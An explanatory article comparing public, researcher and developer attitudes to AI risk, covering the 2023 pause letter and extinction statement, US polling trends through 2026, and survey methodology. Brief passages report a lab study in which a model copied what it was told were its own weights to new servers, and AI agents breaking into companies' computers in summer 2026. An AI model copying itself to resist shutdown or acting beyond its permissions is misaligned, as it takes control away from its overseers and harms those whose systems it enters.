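# Attitudes to AI Risk among the Public and Software Developers, and How AI Safety Claims Are Received

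## What are AI safety narratives, and whose attitudes are being compared?

An AI safety narrative is an account, meant to persuade, of what makes artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous and what people should do about it. Behind many of these accounts is the fear that machines might escape human control. This fear is as old as computing, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It became front-page news in 2023, and pollsters and academics have since asked the public, AI researchers and working programmers how far they share it. The answers are easy to misread because two people who agree that AI is dangerous may have different dangers in mind, and "expert" covers people in very different jobs.

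### Kinds of harm

AI risk, in the broad sense, is any serious harm that AI may cause. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a thousand convincing scam messages. Bengio and colleagues, whose report draws on more than 100 experts, consider this kind of fraud well documented, although nobody has systematic data on how common it is.

Loss of control is harm done by an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions and that they cannot easily stop. For example, a system might copy itself to other computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They cite a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up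 a trained model), which is far short of an escape. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities that a real loss of control would require.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. People might hand the running of economies and armies to AI systems and never recover the ability to overrule them. The term describes an outcome that either misuse or loss of control could cause. At the extreme, extinction could result from a pathogen that terrorists design with a chatbot's help or from a system that escapes its operators, so two poll respondents who fear extinction may disagree about what would cause it. Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will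 catch dangerous behaviour in time.

AI safety narratives also cover everyday harms, which require neither a catastrophe nor malicious intent. These include invented facts, faulty code, biased decisions, lost privacy and lost income. A study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online labour platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Bengio and colleagues left bias, privacy and copyright out of the 2026 edition of their report to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Someone who thinks biased hiring software is the main danger of AI would therefore not find it covered in the leading international report on "AI safety".

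### The two letters of 2023

Two short documents brought the warnings to a wide audience. The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. The institute is a campaigning organisation that the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. When the press reported on the letter a week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's count later reached 31,810.

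The letter listed propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. It cited both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of language models, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Its demand was narrower than many headlines implied. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of products already on the market.

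On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the prize-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had also signed the pause letter, according to Mila, the research institute he founded. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

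The two differ a good deal as persuasion. The pause letter gives a cause (a race to build systems that nobody understands) and a remedy. The extinction statement gives neither, which probably made it easier to sign for people who agreed on little else. It also blurred the line between a general warning and a safety claim, which is a statement by an AI company about how dangerous its system is or how well it manages the danger. In 2025, for example, several companies said they had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders can at least try to check such claims against tests. A chief executive's signature under a sentence about extinction is harder to classify, because it lends a company's authority to a general warning without committing the company to anything testable.

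### Four groups

The general public is the adult population of a country. AI researchers publish research on AI, and most work in universities. Developers write software for a living, whether or not they work on AI. Someone who maintains a bank's payment system is a developer, and may use an AI coding assistant all day without having read a paper on how it works. Employees of AI companies, also called labs, work for the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Some are also researchers or developers, and others are lawyers or sales staff. They see systems before release, and their income depends on the firm whose safety is in question.

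Writers on the subject often confuse these groups. Policy documents, including that of Bengio and colleagues, use "developer" to mean the company that builds a model, not an individual programmer. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", but the signatories included company executives and a former president of Estonia as well as many eminent scientists. Academic surveys also blur the groups. Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe), usefully separated safety specialists from other academics and from people in industry. But the industry category covers any engineer or researcher in machine learning, so it groups an employee of a leading lab with an engineer who tunes a retailer's recommendation system.

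### Three beliefs

"Do you trust AI?" is a poor question because it could refer to at least three things. The first is output trust, which is confidence that what an AI tool produces is correct. The second is institutional trust, which is confidence that a company or public body is competent, honest and well-intentioned. The third is the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, which is a forecast about the technology and doesn't follow from either kind of trust.

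A programmer might accept her coding assistant's work because it passes her tests, yet assume that its maker hides bad news and regard talk of catastrophe as science fiction. Her colleague might think the same company is scrupulously honest because it admits that the assistant makes things up. He checks every line and does not expect a catastrophe either. A third user might find the tool unreliable and the company evasive, and fear a catastrophe for those reasons, believing that a careless firm is selling hospitals and power stations a system it does not understand.

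In practice, these attitudes can occur together. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI corrected fewer of the errors, an example of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny. So a survey may well show a correlation between trust in AI output and general goodwill towards AI. It would still be a mistake to infer one from the other, or to assume that people who use a tool heavily believe its manufacturer.

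Field asked his experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated" and whether technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second, a fair number must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be exaggerated in public debate and still deserve a researcher's attention.

### How to read the surveys

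A poll's results apply to a population only if its respondents resemble that population. Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. For a probability sample, they draw names at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as all residential addresses, as the American pollsters' association AAPOR (2022) describes. Every person then has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in sample, they recruit volunteers through advertisements or through websites that pay people to fill in questionnaires.

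In *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, Pew Research Center put the same questions to three probability-based samples and three opt-in samples in 2021, covering 29,937 American adults in all, and compared the answers with 28 facts known from government data. The probability samples were wrong by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points on the 25 measures for which Pew had figures by age. Pew runs one of the three probability panels, so it was partly evaluating its own work, but it did report that all three overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, because people who join survey panels are unusually public-spirited. The opt-in samples did better on that one measure.

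Much of the opt-in error came from what Pew calls "bogus respondents", who click through surveys for the payment and tend to answer yes to everything. They distort results most on questions about rare beliefs. *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (Undark, 2024) describes a December 2023 poll for The Economist that seemed to show one in five young Americans calling the Holocaust a myth. When Pew Research Center repeated the question with a probability sample, the share among under-30s was 3%, as WPXI reported. If 15% of young respondents say yes regardless and 3% of the others mean it, the poll will show about 18%. There is the same reason to doubt an opt-in poll that reports a startling share of people who expect AI to kill everyone, or who would welcome it.

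For software developers there is often no better option, because no one keeps a list of all developers. The best-known source is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list. *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (Our World in Data, 2026) warns that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey and that the results may not represent developers worldwide. In 2026 Stack Overflow also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession and reworded its question about AI use, so part of any change from 2025 may come from changes to the questionnaire.

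Even a perfect random sample differs from the population by chance, and the margin of error expresses how much. At the usual 95% confidence level it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, it is about 3 points. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (AAPOR, 2023) gives 6.9 points for a subgroup of 200, and a national poll of 1,000 adults would include far fewer than 200 programmers. Change over time is even harder to establish, because a shift of less than about 4 points between two polls of 1,000 people each may be due to chance. The formula does not apply to opt-in samples, even if their publishers report a margin of error, and it does not account for badly worded questions.

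The response rate is the share of invited people who answer, and it is a weak guide to a survey's quality. Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, in *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys*, found that low participation had biased American telephone polls only to a limited extent, and AAPOR (2022) advises readers to look at other signs of accuracy. Low response is a bigger problem when the decision to answer depends on the opinion being measured. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from 111, about 10%. Researchers with strong views on catastrophic risk, in either direction, had more reason to reply than those who find the topic dull. His respondents included about ten safety specialists at most, and the majority of them came through a single fellowship programme, so their average answers are weak evidence about safety specialists elsewhere.

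The wording of a survey matters as much as its sampling. Prompted concern is worry that people report when a survey names the risk, while unprompted concern is worry that they raise in their own words. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll that asked voters after the 2008 US election which issue had mattered most to them. When offered a list, 58% chose the economy. Without a list, only 35% mentioned it, and 43% named something that wasn't on the list. Similarly, a survey that lists "human extinction" as an option will find more people worried about extinction than one that simply asks what worries them about AI. Both results can be true, because the prompted figure measures whether people accept a concern when it is named, and the unprompted figure measures whether they already had it in mind.

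Pew describes other polling problems that are relevant to a subject as unfamiliar as AI. Less informed respondents tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. An earlier question can influence the answer to a later one. Framing, the choice of words and emphasis for the same facts, also affects results. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% favoured letting them assist in "committing suicide".

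Even a million forum posts can't show how common an opinion is, because researchers are counting posts rather than people. One angry user can count as much as a hundred mild ones. Readers who never post aren't counted, and moderators and voting systems affect which comments stay visible. Signature totals have a similar flaw. The 134,015 signatures on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) show that many people support a ban, but not what share of any population does. Forum posts are better evidence of people's arguments than of how many people hold a view, because people there explain their reasons at length and don't have to choose from a pollster's list.

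## What does the public fear about AI, and has that changed?

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, as they were in the summer of 2023. Most expect it to destroy jobs and weaken their privacy, and they worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. When a pollster raises the possibility that AI could threaten human survival, about three in four say it concerns them. AI agents broke into other companies' computers in the summer of 2026, but there is little sign so far that this changed many minds. All the polls below are American, and opinion in other countries may well differ.

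### One question, asked six times

Pew Research Center has asked its panel six times whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The panel is a probability sample, and the latest round had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the dates come from the detailed results for the same survey (Pew Research Center, 2026).

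| Dates of survey | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI rose once, by 14 points within eight months, and has stayed within 2 points of that level since. The share who are equally concerned and excited fell by 10 points and the share who are more excited fell by 5, so most of the net movement came from people with mixed feelings.

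A change in the survey can't explain the 14-point shift between December 2022 and summer 2023. In 2021, Pew's question had described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. Pew later reworded it, but used identical wording in the December 2022 and summer 2023 surveys and ran both entirely online. The shift is also far larger than chance would produce in samples of this kind.

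The release of ChatGPT is the most obvious explanation for the rise, but people probably reacted more to what they heard about AI than to their own experience of it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two weeks before the December survey, when most Americans had yet to try it. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so nearly four in five of those users would have had to become "more concerned" to produce the whole rise. By February 2026 the share of users had climbed to 44% (on a slightly different question), but overall concern had not changed.

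The public also heard warnings about AI. The pause letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement of that May came between the two surveys, so they could have contributed to the rise in concern. The rest of that spring's AI news could have contributed equally well, and Pew asked about AI in daily life, which brings jobs to mind at least as readily as extinction. Job loss was already among the main reasons for concern in 2021. Concern also rose by a similar amount, 13 to 16 points, in every age group, as one would expect if the cause was news that reached nearly everybody. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence produced no second rise, though a first warning may have more effect than a later one. With one survey before the spring of 2023 and one after it, nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product they were about.

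Pew's answer options may partly explain the plateau since then, because someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now badly frightened gives the same answer both times. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Some of that increase came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Even among people with an opinion, though, the "more harm" share rose from about 54% to 62%. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, also found that Americans' views of AI became more negative in 2026 after improving for two years. So opinion probably did worsen again in 2025 and early 2026, but Pew's question is too coarse to show it.

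### The change among younger adults

Pew's steady total also conceals movements in opposite directions. The table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
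| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern among under-30s rose by 16 points in the two years to 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it has fallen by 12 points since 2023. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups shrank from 19 points in 2023 to 4. Even with only 350 under-30s in each survey, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 7 points. But the people in each group change over time. Someone who was 27 in 2021 was in the next age group by 2026, so part of the change comes from teenagers becoming old enough to be surveyed.

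Worry about jobs is the most likely reason. Pew Research Center found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share rose only from 69% to 72%. Quinnipiac University Poll found a wider age gap in March, when 81% of Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers and 57% of the generation before them. But a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Younger adults also have concerns unrelated to jobs. Most of them told Pew that AI would make creativity and human connection harder to find.

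### What people are afraid of

Job losses and privacy are the public's top fears about AI, at least when pollsters name them. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, while 5% said it would mean more. In Pew's February survey, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure.

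In Quinnipiac's March poll, respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, where 45% thought AI would do more harm than good and 43% thought the reverse. On education, 64% expected more harm and 27% more good. This difference suggests that respondents are judging particular uses of AI rather than only expressing a general dislike of the technology. Some objections also have little to do with how capable the systems are. Sixty-five percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and of those, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% water use.

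Many also worry about AI's effect on politics. In April 2026, Chapman University asked specifically about AI for the first time in its annual survey of Americans' fears. The Greek news site Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reported that 51.9% of the 1,221 respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1%) and a world war involving the United States (58%). AI harming the economy ranked seventh, at 49.7%. AI had not appeared in the top ten before, but Chapman had not asked specifically about it in earlier surveys.

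These are fears of misuse or of social effects. Fear of loss of control is also common, but people put it second when they have to choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The poll surveyed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order a week earlier without forcing a choice. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and more worried about people using the models to harm others.

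The most quoted number of the autumn came from the same Quinnipiac poll, in which 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38% of them very concerned and 35% somewhat. The question asked about a possibility, so a respondent who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned. It also didn't specify how the threat would arise. Some of the 73% may have been thinking of a dictator with an AI-designed weapon, which would fit with the greater fear of misuse.

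Some respondents may also have been reporting a general mood. In March, when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, 38% said "very", the same share that later said so about human survival. This may be a coincidence, but if people were answering the survival question on its merits, we would expect fewer to be very concerned about the end of humanity than about AI as a whole, which includes its effects on their jobs and their children's schoolwork.

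### How fast should AI develop?

Four national polls in the second half of September 2026 asked about the pace of AI. They came from Quinnipiac, CBS, Reuters with the polling firm Ipsos, and AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Straits Times reported the Reuters/Ipsos poll in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and Labow (2026) gives the AP-NORC results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

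| Poll | Dates, September 2026 | Sample | Finding on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 adults from YouGov's volunteer panel, ±2.5 points | Most want to slow AI down; very few want to stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 | 1,277 adults online, ±3 points | 55% call slowing down a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 adults, random telephone sample, ±3.5 points | 30% would stop work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% would slow down |
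| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 adults from a probability panel, online and by telephone, ±2.9 points | 64% say AI is developing too quickly, 27% at about the right pace, 8% too slowly |

In each poll, many more people want AI to go slower than faster. Support for stopping varies a good deal, probably because the wording differs. Quinnipiac offered a halt "until their safety can be evaluated", which is close to what the pause letter asked for, and three in ten people chose it. In the CBS poll, very few people chose to stop AI completely. Someone who had signed the pause letter could consistently have chosen Quinnipiac's temporary halt and rejected the complete stop in the CBS poll. The remaining 23% in the Quinnipiac poll chose one of two other options or gave no answer.

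Reuters/Ipsos found the least support for slowing down, 55%, but almost a third of its respondents were unsure or did not answer. It was apparently easier in this poll than in others for people to say they had no view. Most respondents (69%) also said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. This matters because it is easier to agree with a proposal that industry leaders have just made than to come up with it oneself.

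Americans' views on slowing AI development if China does not slow down depend on how pollsters ask the question. In the CBS poll, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and most also wanted development to slow. When Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23% said staying ahead of the rest of the world was. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People seem to want both safety and a lead, and most put safety first when they can't have both. None of these polls included information about the downsides of a slowdown for respondents.

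### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change opinion?

The best test is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster before and after the incidents. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. In late September the figures were 53% and 34%. Combining the two polls' margins of error gives a margin of √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points, for the difference between them. The true change in the "more harm" share therefore lies between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3, so a large increase is very unlikely. The share had already risen from 44% to 55% before the summer.

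Reuters/Ipsos found a rise. In September, 39% of its respondents thought that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. To see whether 3 points is more than noise, one can extend the formula for a single poll to a difference between two:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was the same size, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. The August sample would have had to be about 4,800, nearly four times as large, for the rise to exceed the margin. Even this test is lenient, because the formula assumes simple random samples and ignores rounding. If both polls had the 3-point margin that Reuters/Ipsos published for September,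 the margin on the difference would be 4.2 points. The rise may be real, but these two polls aren't enough to establish it.

August is a weak baseline because news of the first incident had already come out over the summer. In September, an Anthropic researcher also resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity, and company leaders called for a slowdown. If later polls show a clear rise, it will be hard to attribute it to the hacking alone.

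Opinion on the pace of AI looks just as stable, though the figures come from different pollsters. In January, Fox News found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, as did 64% in AP-NORC's September poll. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, which lowers its figure relative to AP-NORC's. The Economist's polls with YouGov show how little small differences mean. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71% in mid-May, but the figure was 65% in the poll of 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026). A six-point rise in August could have been mistaken for an effect of rogue agents.

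One pollster, YouGov, does report a marked change. Its *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) drew on an Economist poll of 18 to 21 September, amid that month's news. Some specific worries may have jumped while broader judgements stayed the same. Quinnipiac's repeated question concerns daily life, and a break-in at a technology company does not make anyone's daily dealings with AI more harmful. Someone could be newly afraid that AI will escape human control and still give the same answer as in March. To find out, a pollster would need to have asked about AI acting on its own, in the same words, before and after July.

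Opinion also had limited room to get worse. By February, more than six in ten already thought AI was moving too quickly, and only 2% thought it was moving too slowly. The incidents confirmed the fears of people who had expected trouble, but their greater certainty would not be visible in a survey that only counts how many people hold a view.

### How deep the concern goes

All of these figures measure prompted concern. If pollsters asked an open question about the country's most important problem, fewer people would probably name AI than if it were on a list of options, as happened with the economy in the 2008 election poll. The Chapman survey compares AI with other fears, and AI ranks high, but that survey also prompted respondents by naming AI.

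Three people interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article each worried about a different danger from AI, though three interviews can't show what the public as a whole thinks. A truck driver in Minnesota worried most about his job, and imagined driverless lorries running day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, as something that "people relate to". A teacher in Utah worried about children and privacy. A retirement-age Republican in Albuquerque thought AI would make people lazy and cause them to lose personal connections, but the speed of it didn't bother her.

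Another sign of shallow concern is that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Pew found a smaller gap in February, when 40% expected a negative effect on society over 20 years and 31% expected one on themselves. The difference may be reasonable, since AI could reduce job opportunities overall while making only a minority of workers' jobs obsolete. Still, people seldom vote or campaign over a danger they expect to affect someone else. That expectation may be changing, as the share of workers worried about their own jobs was up from 21% a year earlier.

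### Party, sex, age and use

Democrats and Republicans both tend to worry about AI, but Democrats worry more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The gap was far wider for strong concern, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans very concerned. In YouGov's September poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Concern also differed by sex in the Quinnipiac poll, where 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned.

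Democrats and Republicans may be starting to divide over the pace of AI development. Around the start of June, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%, widening the gap from 5 points to 22. President Trump came out against slowing down between the two polls, and Republicans may have followed him. But the pollsters use different panels and questions, and a CBS poll in mid-September found that views on AI did not closely follow party or age. Neither party has much of an advantage on the issue so far. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

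Polls disagree about which age group is more worried, partly because they ask about different things. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* summarises a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one. The age breakdown in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) shows that 53% of under-30s expected a negative effect in February and March, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over. Pew also found younger adults more pessimistic about society. On the pace of AI, Fox News found in January that over-65s were more likely than under-30s to think it was moving too fast, but in AP-NORC's September poll under-30s were more concerned. That reversal fits the trend in Pew's series, though it would be better evidence if one pollster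 had asked the same question at both dates.

People who use AI a lot are less pessimistic about it than people who don't. In the Annenberg survey, 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 47% of light users and 46% of non-users. In the Chapman survey, 46% of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never use it. Familiarity with AI may make people less worried about it.

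National trends do not support the idea that using AI makes people less concerned about it. The share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, and concern did not fall. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet concern has grown most among the youngest adults. A simpler explanation for users' more favourable views is that people who dislike AI avoid it, which would produce the same pattern even if using AI changed nobody's opinion. Greater self-reported knowledge, unlike use, seems to go with more concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

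## Do AI researchers worry about the same things as the public?

AI researchers and the public fear much the same harms from AI, above all disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers expect far more benefit from AI than the public does, which explains most of the difference in outlook. In surveys, only 3% of researchers call extinction their main worry, while about half put the chance of it, or of something comparably bad, at 5% or more. These results are compatible, because a researcher can think extinction is possible and still worry more about something else. Most of the evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, so researchers' views may have changed since.

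### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey of AI researchers in this literature. The team, at University College London (UCL), drew its sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They listed 165,226 people who had posted papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision or language processing between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The list included scientists from other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were unpaid.

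The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Of those, 5,318 finished it, and the published results use responses from 4,260, or 4.3% of the people invited. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter in the United States. About 77% had jobs at universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. With a sample this large, chance error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. Self-selection is the bigger risk, and the team concedes that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

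For comparison with the public, the team reused questions from a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or match the risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI won't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
| Three most chosen harms | Disinformation, use of data without consent, cybercrime | The same three |

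The 87% includes researchers who think the risks are as large as the benefits, so not all of them think the benefits are greater. The public was also more undecided, with about 15% choosing neither side on the balance of risks and benefits, compared with 4% of researchers. Among people who chose, 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks. This narrows the gap from 30 points to 24, which is still large.

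The lists of harms differ only at fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and researchers put reduced social interaction. Both groups picked from a list, so they agree about prompted concerns, but a shared ranking doesn't prove that they worry equally. The comparison is also between researchers worldwide and the public of one country, who were surveyed a year earlier. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial difference between UK-based researchers and the rest on any major issue.

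Researchers were optimistic about AI but not about the companies that sell it. A majority thought the technology industry had too much say over research priorities. Only a quarter would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and even among researchers in industry, 43% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creators. Two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the effects. But researchers in industry were more likely than those in universities to say the public worries too much about AI's risks.

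### The gap is mostly about benefits

Other surveys find the same gap in optimism. A 2025 Pew Research Center report compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. However, O'Donovan and colleagues note that both groups wanted more regulation.

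The size of the gap depends on who counts as an expert. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of AI and language technology practitioners and 10% of the public had favourable views of AI's long-term impact. Both figures are lower than Pew's, but in each study the favourable share was about three times as high among experts or practitioners as among the public. Inaccurate information was among the most pressing concerns in both studies.

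A 2025 paper by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard provides the best evidence that the disagreement concerns benefits. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with the public, using a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group respondents with similar patterns of answers about AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
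|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among scientists was that AI brings both high risks and high benefits. The names suggest that "positive" means high benefits with low risks and "sceptical" means the reverse. If so, adding up the rows gives about 62% of scientists who saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public, and 50% of scientists who saw high risks, compared with 47% of the public. The two groups would then barely differ about risk, and a scientist's enthusiasm for AI would be poor evidence that she thinks it is safe.

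The public is gloomier about AI than experts are, even though it expects slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median date for the same milestone was 2037. People who expect less from AI also have less to lose by restraining it, which may partly explain why they want more restraint.

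Researchers and the public can make similar forecasts and still disagree about what should be done. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put identical questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024, which allows a cleaner comparison than the ONS survey does. The survey covered a narrower subject, whether AI systems will ever be able to feel and perceive. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and the median member of the public at 30%, and overall the two groups' forecasts did not differ significantly. But 41% of the public and only 17% of researchers agreed that companies should never choose to build such systems, and 66% of the public wanted immediate regulation, compared with 41% of researchers.

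### What the 3% figure measures

Besides the lists, the UCL team asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk.

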